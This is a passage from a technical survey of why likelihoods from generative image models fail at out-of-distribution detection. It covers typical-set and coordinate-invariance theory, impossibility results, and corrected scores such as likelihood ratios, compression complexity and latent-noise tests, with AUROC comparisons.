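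Comparisons between datasets also leave out the classifier whose errors a likelihood-based warning is supposed to catch. Any label that a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a house number is wrong, so comparing CIFAR-10 images with house numbers can't show whether likelihood would separate the photos of dogs in fog that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

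## What theorems say a density can and cannot detect

Flows trained on CIFAR-10 give higher density to images of house numbers than to their training data. Either the models estimate the density of these images wrongly, or density is the wrong quantity to check. Better training could fix only the first problem. Theorems help separate the two because they can assume the exact density, which nobody has for photographs.

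### The typical-set hypothesis

Samples from a high-dimensional distribution may almost never land where its density is highest. Consider a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour photograph. Its density peaks at 0, but its samples lie about √3072, or 55.4, units away, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The density falls with distance r from the centre as exp(−r²/2), while the amount of space at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹. The product

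r³⁰⁷¹ × exp(−r²/2)

is largest at r = √3071, which is also about 55.4. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, so the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high. Yet practically no sample lands near the centre, because there is so little space there.

In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that house numbers occupy a similar position under a model of CIFAR-10, with high density but hardly any probability. An input belongs to the typical set if its negative log density is within a margin ε of the average, which is the entropy H:

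H − ε ≤ −log p(x) ≤ H + ε.

For the bell curve, a margin of 100 nats gives a shell between 53.6 and 57.2 units from the centre, and about 99% of samples lie in this shell. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) points out that such a shell cannot contain the mean. A typicality test therefore flags inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

An exact density can fail in this way. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the entropies, the highest AUROC a nearly perfect model can reach falls as dimensions are added. In the earlier example of two bell curves around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the AUROC is 0.06 in one dimension and 0.01 in two.

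It is less clear whether photographs behave like this. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, compared with 0.16 for PixelCNN++. They argue that the reversals may come from high-dimensional probability and not from a defect of deep models. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so the result shows only that a reversal doesn't require a neural network, and a perfect model might not produce a reversal. Wang and colleagues also note that the known proofs of concentration cover only special kinds of distribution, which don't include natural images.

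The typical set is also a questionable standard for what counts as ordinary. Suppose pixel values vary independently around 128, a middle grey, with a standard deviation of 20. The typicality test flags a plain grey image with every value at 128 because it lies at the centre of the distribution. But it accepts one with every value at 148, which is exactly the typical distance from the centre. The model would almost never produce either image. Wang and colleagues construct a similar case from a sequence that keeps repeating the same two values. The general reason, according to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, is that OOD data can have the same average density as ordinary data if their lower entropy offsets the penalty for differing from the model.

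Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The image at 128 is very atypical in its distance from the centre, but its average brightness is typical. The average brightness of the image at 148 is 55 standard deviations from the mean.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) makes a related objection with coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails has a probability of only 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵, but there are 2.4 × 10²³ of them. The typical set contains those sequences and leaves out the all-heads sequence. Replacing one of them with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so being small and highly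 probable can't be what makes the typical set special.

A hundred heads in a row would still make most people suspicious, because a two-headed coin would produce them every time and this coin almost never would. Seventy-five heads followed by 25 tails would also look suspicious, although that sequence is in the typical set. In both cases the suspicion comes from comparing two explanations, which requires more than a single density.

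### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh question density even when the model is perfect and the data have few dimensions. They start from a principle. With unlimited data, whether an input counts as an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which someone records it, provided the change of coordinates is continuous and invertible and so loses no information. An ideal classifier satisfies this principle. Density doesn't, because stretching space lowers it. In one dimension, if z = f(x) and f is increasing, then

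p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / f′(x).

The cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability that a random input is at most x, gives the most striking case. Its slope is the density p_X(x), so using z = F(x) as the new coordinate gives

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1.

For a standard bell curve, the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, a ratio of 90. The change of coordinates moves these points to 0.5 and 0.99865. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 shrinks to a width of 0.0797, and the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 shrinks to 0.0009. Each interval keeps its probability, and its width now equals that probability, so the density is 1 in both places. A density threshold must then accept every input or none. The typicality test accepts every input, because every log density equals the average.

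In more dimensions, the same method transforms the first coordinate, then the second given the first, and so on. It makes any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region uniform. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that coordinates exist in which the density equals almost any positive score s(x). In one dimension, stretching space by p_X(x) / s(x) achieves this, because it divides the density by that factor and leaves s(x). Someone could therefore choose coordinates that reverse the ranking of inputs by density.

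Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points and leave the distribution the same. For example, if points are spread evenly over a disc, the inner part can be rotated by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing towards the edge. Opposite points in the inner part change places, but the points are still spread evenly. This matters for flows, which map images to a standard bell curve, because many different maps produce the same curve and can put different images near its centre.

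The puzzle about the typical set also depends on coordinates. If one describes each point of the 3,072-dimensional bell curve by its direction and its distance r from the centre, the density along any direction is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹ × exp(−r²/2). This density is zero at the centre and highest at 55.4 units, where the samples are.

Ordinary image formats involve choices of this kind too. If brightness is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a camera stores its square root, a stored value of 0.9 has nine times the density of a stored value of 0.1. Le Lan and Dinh give an example in which the standard red, green and blue values mislead a perfect density model. Most of the 15,625 pixels in an image are nearly black, with each colour value anywhere between 0 and 10. About 16 are white, and one or two are a dark grey just outside the black range. The black pixels are spread over a volume of colours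 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. The density check would flag the grey pixels, which look almost black, and accept the white ones, which anyone would notice. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

### What a good representation adds

Nobody designs coordinates to defeat a detector, and a well-chosen representation can reflect knowledge of which differences matter. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the animals are dogs and half are cats, and breeds within each species are equally common, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model of breeds would assign every dog a much lower probability than any cat. A model that records only the species would give dogs and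 cats equal probability, which would suit someone who wanted to detect other animals.

Experiments support this reply up to a point. Besides their 47 tables, Kim and colleagues tested a flow on ten collections of image and text features computed by other networks. It beat six other deep detectors on nine of the ten. Its AUROC was 0.95 on features of CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.58 on features of house numbers and 0.50 on features of film reviews. The features seem to have separated the anomalies well in some collections and hardly at all in others, and an engineer can't tell beforehand from the density of ordinary data which kind of collection they have.

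A ratio of two densities doesn't have this weakness. Let p be the density of ordinary inputs and q the density of OOD inputs. A change of coordinates divides both by the same factor:

q_Z(z) / p_Z(z) = (q_X(x) / f′(x)) / (p_X(x) / f′(x)) = q_X(x) / p_X(x).

Suppose that at x = 3 in the bell-curve example, OOD inputs have a density of 0.044, ten times that of ordinary inputs. After the change to z = F(x), the densities are 10 and 1, so the ratio is still ten.

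The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that flagging inputs by this ratio catches the most OOD inputs for a given false-alarm rate. For each unit of volume, flagging a small region around x adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the share of OOD inputs caught, so the best strategy is to flag the regions with the highest q(x) / p(x) first. Suppose there are three kinds of input, which make up 90%, 5% and 5% of ordinary inputs and 20%, 10% and 70% of OOD inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagging the third kind catches 70% of OOD inputs, while flagging the second catches only 10%. The second and third kinds are equally probable among ordinary inputs, so a density check can't distinguish them.

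The lemma also shows that choosing coordinates amounts to assuming a distribution for OOD inputs. Ranking inputs by low density in the coordinate z is the same as ranking them by high f′(x) / p_X(x), which treats f′(x) as the density of OOD inputs. Using x itself assumes, as Bishop did, that OOD inputs are spread evenly over x. Using z = F(x) assumes that they have the same distribution as ordinary inputs, which leaves nothing to detect. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios because they make the assumption explicit, but an engineer still has to guess how the anomalies are distributed.

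### No test detects every kind of unfamiliar input

Zhang and colleagues prove that a cleverer test couldn't avoid the guess. Essentially any score that reduces an input to a single number does no better than chance on some OOD distribution, even if the score uses the exact density of the ordinary data.

The proof changes which inputs produce the scores without changing the scores' distribution. Suppose ordinary data follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and the score is the log density, which depends only on distance from the centre. We make new samples by moving each ordinary one to the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre the same. For example, (0.2, 1.4) moves to (1, 1). The new samples lie on a line that ordinary samples almost never touch, but their log densities have the same distribution as those of ordinary samples,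 so the AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test also fails because it uses only the log density.

A different score, such as the distance from the diagonal, would catch these inputs. The theorem means that each test has inputs it misses, though another test may detect them. It doesn't show how often a deployed system would meet such inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify which OOD distributions they care about before comparing methods.

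Their second result is that no test can perfectly separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones if some OOD inputs could also have come from the ordinary distribution. This limit may be negligible in practice. For example, two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 units apart overlap everywhere, since neither density reaches zero. But given one random draw from each, the best test ranks the pair wrongly less than once in a trillion times.

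When ordinary and unfamiliar data overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the right one. A model whose density is proportional to p(x) / q(x), the ratio of the ordinary data's density to the unfamiliar data's, misrepresents the ordinary data but ranks inputs in the best possible order. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a milder case by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs. The smaller model fitted worse than the true one (3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45) but detected celebrity faces better (an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96).

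### The case for estimation error

Because of these consequences, Zhang and colleagues doubt that collections such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap at all. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If so, the true density at a house number is zero, and any density the models assign there is an error.

Such an error may barely affect the training objective. Suppose there are a million ordinary images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images with a true probability of zero. A model that moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images gives each of them 10⁻⁶ and each ordinary image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image now ranks above every ordinary one, although 99% of the model's samples are still ordinary. The average log probability of ordinary images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability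 is enough to produce the same ranking, and the average falls by only 0.0001 nats.

This kind of example applies to house numbers if they occupy a much smaller volume than CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible, because far more combinations of pixels produce a textured pattern than a smooth one. Maximum likelihood also encourages the error, because it penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to real data but hardly at all for spreading a little probability elsewhere.

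The typical-set hypothesis also relies on the fact that a small region can have high density and almost no probability. The two accounts disagree about whether the true distribution contains such a region or only the model does. Zhang and colleagues note that Nalisnick and colleagues defined their test by the model's typical set and did not discuss estimation error. The test could therefore succeed under either account. Flagging unusually high densities might work simply because it corrects a known fault in the model.

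Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST clothing and lower that of handwritten digits, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. But the training used the digits, so the result doesn't show that a better fit to clothing alone would remove the reversal.

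### Whether the distributions overlap

The two papers reach different conclusions largely because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive at every possible input, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the relevant data sets don't overlap, so the density of ordinary data is zero at every OOD input. Dividing zero by f′(x) still gives zero, so no change of coordinates can rank an OOD input above an ordinary one. With an exact density, flagging every input with zero density would then detect OOD inputs perfectly.

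Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. They also warn against trusting geometric intuition in so many dimensions. The point about noise is correct but weaker than it sounds, because a positive density can still be extremely low. If an image of a house number is 100 noise standard deviations from the nearest image that CIFAR-10 could contain, its log density is about 5,000 nats lower than at that image. Reversing the order of the two densities would require a change of coordinates that expands volume about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times more around the CIFAR-10 image than around the house number.

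No finite collection of photographs can settle whether Zhang and colleagues' assumption holds, and they acknowledge that it is untestable. It seems reasonable for house numbers and CIFAR-10, but it is harder to defend for a camera in light fog, where some of the unfamiliar images could also have appeared in the training data. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues still cited both the typical-set hypothesis and estimation error when they reviewed the failures of likelihood.

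Even if the ordinary and OOD distributions don't overlap, a detector has to learn where the ordinary one ends. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this can be impossible from ordinary samples alone, which disproves an earlier conjecture. Infinitely many pairs of non-overlapping distributions are consistent with any finite set of ordinary samples. An unsampled point between two samples might belong to either distribution.

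Extra assumptions make detection learnable. One is that the two distributions are more than a known distance τ apart. A detector can then safely accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. As examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all ordinary inputs. Another assumption is that the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a smooth enough density. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, under either assumption, the number of examples needed has a fixed limit only if the ordinary data also lie within a region of known size.

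These guarantees may be of little use for images, because they can require an enormous number of examples. If images vary in 20 independent directions, each divided into ten intervals, a detector that needs an example for every combination of intervals needs 10²⁰ examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems, but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible pair of distributions, but a method could still work on the pairs engineers encounter.

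### When a better density is a worse detector

Li and colleagues argue that a density answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(in-distribution | x) = (P(OOD) / P(in-distribution)) × (q(x) / p(x)).

A model of ordinary data estimates only p(x). The same p(x) is compatible with high or low odds, depending on q(x).

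In one example, ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and out-of-distribution data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The points −2 and 2 have the same ordinary density, 0.054, so an exact density model gives them the same score. But the ratio of out-of-distribution density to ordinary density, q(x) / p(x), equals exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. A detector should therefore probably flag an input at 2 but almost certainly not one at −2.

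The AUROC is the probability of correctly ranking a random ordinary input X and a random OOD input Y. The ratio increases with x, so it ranks the pair correctly when Y > X. The difference Y − X has mean 2 and variance 2, so the ratio's AUROC is 0.921. The exact density ranks the pair correctly when Y is farther from zero than X, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921. Its AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.855.

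Suppose the model is N(μ, 1) and training can choose any μ. The best fit is μ = 0, but the AUROC rises towards 0.921 as μ goes to minus infinity. The table shows, however, that a bad fit doesn't improve detection by itself. Its second column gives the KL divergence between the ordinary data and the model.

| Mean of the model | Error in fit (nats) | AUROC if OOD data follow N(2, 1) | AUROC if OOD data follow N(−2, 1) |
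|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |

Moving the model away from the OOD inputs improves detection, but moving it the same distance towards them makes the score no better than guessing. If half the OOD inputs came from each side, q(x) / p(x) would increase with distance from zero, so the exact density would rank inputs in the best possible order. In this example, the model that fits best is therefore also the best detector if we know how far away the OOD inputs are but not in which direction.

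Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with real images. They took features from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet and fitted one bell curve to each class, with a shared covariance matrix describing how the features vary together. As they gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, the fit to ordinary data steadily worsened but detection of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, steadily improved. A plausible reason is that the fitted matrix gives most weight to directions in which ordinary features barely vary, but new classes may differ in other directions.

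They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The worst-fitting flows did poorly, but beyond a certain point, better fits lowered the AUROC. Kim and colleagues also saw no advantage from more flexible flows on tabular data, where the simple flow NICE had a higher average AUROC than RealNVP, which can represent more complicated densities.

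Li and colleagues used a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet to detect unfamiliar images. They scored each image by the model's denoising loss, which approximates its lower bound on likelihood. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

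All these image models are imperfect, so the experiments can't show how an exact density would perform, and Zhang and colleagues could still attribute the failures to estimation error. But the experiments show that comparing two models' likelihoods on ordinary data is not a safe way to choose between them. That comparison is often the only one available before deployment, because it needs no examples of what might go wrong.

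## Experiments with corrected likelihood scores

The ideal score is a ratio of two densities, but engineers usually can't estimate one of them, the density of unfamiliar inputs. Since 2019, researchers have therefore compared the likelihood with a substitute for that density, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Substitutes include the average likelihood of ordinary images, the likelihood under a model of noisy images, and the size of a compressed file.

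### The typicality test, for one input or many

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of M inputs when

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε.

They estimate the entropy H by averaging the negative log density over the training images, which worked much better than averaging over samples from the model. To set ε, they draw many batches from held-out ordinary images and choose a value that only 1% of those batches exceed. The test assumes that unfamiliar data have a higher or lower average likelihood than ordinary data.

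Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the negative log density has a standard deviation of 10 for every kind of image, with a mean of 100 for ordinary images and 90 for unfamiliar ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flags about 6% of single unfamiliar images but 99% of batches of 25. However, the whole batch has to be unfamiliar. If only one of the 25 images is unfamiliar, the average falls by 0.4 and the test flags about 1.2% of such batches, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

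With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, every batch of ten, and about 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 batches. Serrà and colleagues list the 42% as 0.420 in a table of AUROCs, where it looks worse than guessing. Larger batches can't help much when the likelihoods overlap. Even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. With a Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could flag the photographs and accept the faces.

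A camera system usually needs a decision on each image separately, and single-image results are weaker. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69 on house numbers, Bomatter and colleagues report 0.79, and Serrà and colleagues report 0.85 with Glow. On celebrity faces, the same three papers report 0.77, 0.42 and 0.46, respectively.

### Likelihood ratios against a background model

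Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model to account for the uninteresting parts of an input. Their score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. The background model p₀ has the same architecture as p but trains on copies of the data in which a random fraction of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, have new values. This noise destroys shapes but preserves broad statistics, such as how much of a picture is black. The method assumes that an input consists of a background and some independent content, and that both models describe the background equally well, so that it cancels.

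For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood rose with the share of black pixels (a correlation of 0.85), so handwritten digits, which are mostly black, tended to score high. Using the likelihood ratio instead raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.095 to about 0.93.

The genomics test is closer to a real deployment, because a classifier that identifies bacteria from short pieces of DNA will receive sequences from species that nobody had discovered when it was trained. Ren and colleagues trained on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, tuned the method on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested it on 60 discovered later. Each input was a sequence of 250 letters. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which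 varies widely between bacteria but is little help in telling whether a class is new.

Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.626, the best classifier-based method had 0.697, and the likelihood ratio had 0.755. The ratio was a real improvement but still a poor detector, with a false-positive rate of 47% at a true-positive rate of 80%. Classes genetically farther from the training data were easier to detect.

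Ren and colleagues chose the noise rate using other unfamiliar data, which may have given the method some information about the test data in advance. For CIFAR-10 they used greyscale versions of its images, which are simpler than the originals, as pictures of house numbers are. They add that simulated OOD data can be used instead. The genomics split is fairer, since an engineer in 2016 would have had the earlier discoveries to tune on.

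Kim and Yoon later applied a likelihood ratio to ten pairs of image datasets using ResFlow, a more recent flow. The ratio helped detect house numbers when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10. But when the flow was trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, the AUROC of likelihood alone was 0.98, while the ratio's was 0.09.

### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. If L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension and d is the number of values in the image, their score is

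S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x),

and a high value marks an image as unfamiliar. They interpret the compressor as a universal model that gives an image of B compressed bits a probability of 2⁻ᴮ. S is then a likelihood ratio, and it measures how badly the trained model does relative to a general-purpose one.

Subtracting the file size can reverse a ranking. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 3.5 bits per value to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.4 to encode an image of a house number. The other numbers in this table are invented.

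| Image | Model (bits per value) | Compressor (bits per value) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| House number | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Unfamiliar photograph with fine texture | 4.0 | 5.4 | −1.4 |

The textured photograph is the most suspicious of the three by likelihood alone, and the house number is the least. S reverses the order. The correction fixes the error on the house number but creates a new one on the textured photograph. A compressor that needed 4.0 bits for the house number would give it a score of −1.6 and bring back the original error.

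With Glow and a recent compressor called FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, on faces from 0.621 to 0.863, and on traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. The choice of compressor can greatly affect the AUROC. When Glow was trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, it was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

The method needs no unfamiliar data and has no settings to tune apart from the choice of model and compressor. The choice of compressor builds in an assumption that unfamiliar images are smooth and repetitive, since those are the images it compresses best. This assumption suits cases where the unfamiliar images are house numbers, but for a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues found that the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.729.

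Results for models trained on faces and tested on house numbers are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 for the compressor correction, Kim and Yoon report 0.80 for a complexity-based score, and Bomatter and colleagues report 0.08. Each team used a different generative model, and the teams may also have differed in details such as the compressor or how they shrank the faces.

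### Likelihood regret and density of states estimation

Likelihood regret, the score based on a variational autoencoder's amortization gap, can be written as

regret(x) = max over q of ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q_encoder).

In the earlier example with two possible codes, an encoder that outputs 50% for each code has a regret of log(0.05 / 0.04), or 0.22 nats, and one that swaps the correct percentages has a regret of 0.83 nats. The score therefore depends on the encoder's mistake and can be the same for common and rare inputs. It can identify unfamiliar inputs only if encoders make larger mistakes on them, so it would miss an unfamiliar image that is easy to encode.

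*Likelihood Regret* reports that many earlier corrections fail on variational autoencoders and that regret gave the best overall results on these models. The method needs no background data, but Bomatter and colleagues point out that it requires a new optimisation for every input, which would be a burden for a system that has to respond quickly.

Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the typicality test to several statistics at once. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term. The method fits a smooth one-dimensional density kⱼ to each statistic Tⱼ over the training data and flags inputs with a high value of

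−Σⱼ log kⱼ(Tⱼ(x)).

If an image's latent term is 40 nats below average and its volume term is 40 nats above, the two cancel and its likelihood is ordinary, but the separate terms can still show that the image is unusual. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs are unusual in at least one of the chosen statistics.

In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, it did only slightly better than typicality on most pairs. Both methods also rated some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds among the most suspicious images, because those photographs have unusually high likelihoods.

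### Testing whether the latent vector looks like noise

Bomatter and colleagues (2026) examine the latent vector instead of the likelihood. They use a continuous normalizing flow, in which a network specifies how each point moves, and solving a differential equation turns noise into an image or an image back into noise. If the flow is perfect, the 3,072 latent values of an ordinary photograph should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

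Like the plain grey image that passes the typicality test, a latent vector can have the typical length without looking like noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has exactly the typical length for five dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent vector has one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros.

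The new method, Signal in the Noise, runs two tests on the D values of the vector. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them with a bell curve:

A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1) / D) × [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This catches the vector of zeros, but it takes no account of the order in which the values originally appeared. If someone sorted the values of a genuine noise vector and used the result as a new latent vector, A would stay the same.

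The other test looks for such patterns. It splits the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. The result is close to 1 for pure noise and higher when a few frequencies dominate, as they would in the sorted vector. The method converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out ordinary images and uses the larger percentile as the score. An engineer can therefore set the false-positive rate without unfamiliar data, though this doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

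The table shows AUROCs for single images. All the scores in a row come from the same flow, and the complexity correction uses PNG.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Complexity correction | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
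| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. The likelihood results were much as the experiments with greyed and noisy images would suggest, with an AUROC of 0.19 for reduced contrast, 0.26 for defocus and 0.33 for fog, but 1.00 for Gaussian noise. Signal in the Noise had the highest average AUROC, 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states estimation and 0.69 for typicality. Its weakest results were 0.60 for reduced contrast and 0.64 for fog, which matter for cameras used outdoors.

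The method also wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds. The flow doesn't turn these backgrounds into proper noise, so patches of them remain visible in the latent vector. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's architecture is probably responsible. Similar imperfections may help detection, since some images of house numbers leave checkerboard patterns that the frequency test picks up. A flow with a different architecture might leave different or fewer traces.

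The method also has a theoretical gap. For a perfect flow, the latent vectors of a data set follow the bell curve if and only if the data follow the training distribution. But this holds for whole distributions, and the method tests one vector at a time. If a source produced the same ordinary-looking latent vector every time, its vectors would not follow the bell curve, yet each one would pass the test.

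### Adding noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

The noise experiment by Kim and Yoon worked only because they knew which images were unfamiliar. Their full method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a second network to decide how much noise each image gets. ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes features for the test image and for every training image. If λ is the highest cosine similarity between the test image's features and those of any training image, the score is

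log p(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ).

With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.60 gets 0.16. The extra noise lowers the likelihood of the less similar image. The method assumes that unfamiliar images have features unlike those of any training image.

The table gives AUROCs for all ten pairs. "Noise alone" means that the flow received no image, only noise whose strength depended on the similarity (with α = 0.1). The last column uses only λ, without a flow.

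| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
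| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Similarity alone matches or beats the full method on nine of the ten pairs. When the flow receives only noise, it can measure only the noise's strength, which comes from λ. The detection therefore comes almost entirely from the ImageNet classifier. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat similarity alone. They present the result as evidence that entropy governs a flow's likelihoods, and it supports that claim.

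To test whether the flow adds anything when the similarity is less reliable, they also replaced λ with random numbers that averaged 0.65 for ordinary images and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones, which gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With a flow trained on house numbers, SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the plain likelihood had already scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so adding noise guided by a poor similarity score made detection worse.

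### Comparing batches inside a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables from small parts. Input nodes describe single variables, product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The final node, or root, gives the probability of the whole record, but every other node also gives a probability for its own group of variables. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collect these node probabilities into a vector L(x) and measure

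distance = ‖E_model[L(x)] − average of L(x) over the batch‖.

Suppose a circuit has two independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.8. The average probability that an input node gives to its own data is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the average at the root, which covers the whole record, is 0.68² = 0.4624. Now take a large batch in which the first variable is always "yes" and the second is "yes" 63% of the time. The root's average is still 0.4624, but the averages at the two input nodes are now 0.80 and 0.578, and the distance between this pair and the original pair is about 0.16.

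The method assumes that a shift changes the average at one or more of the chosen nodes, because different distributions that have the same averages at all these nodes have a distance of zero. The circuit's structure allows the mean and covariance of L(x) to be calculated exactly, so setting the threshold requires no held-out data. So far the method handles only discrete variables.

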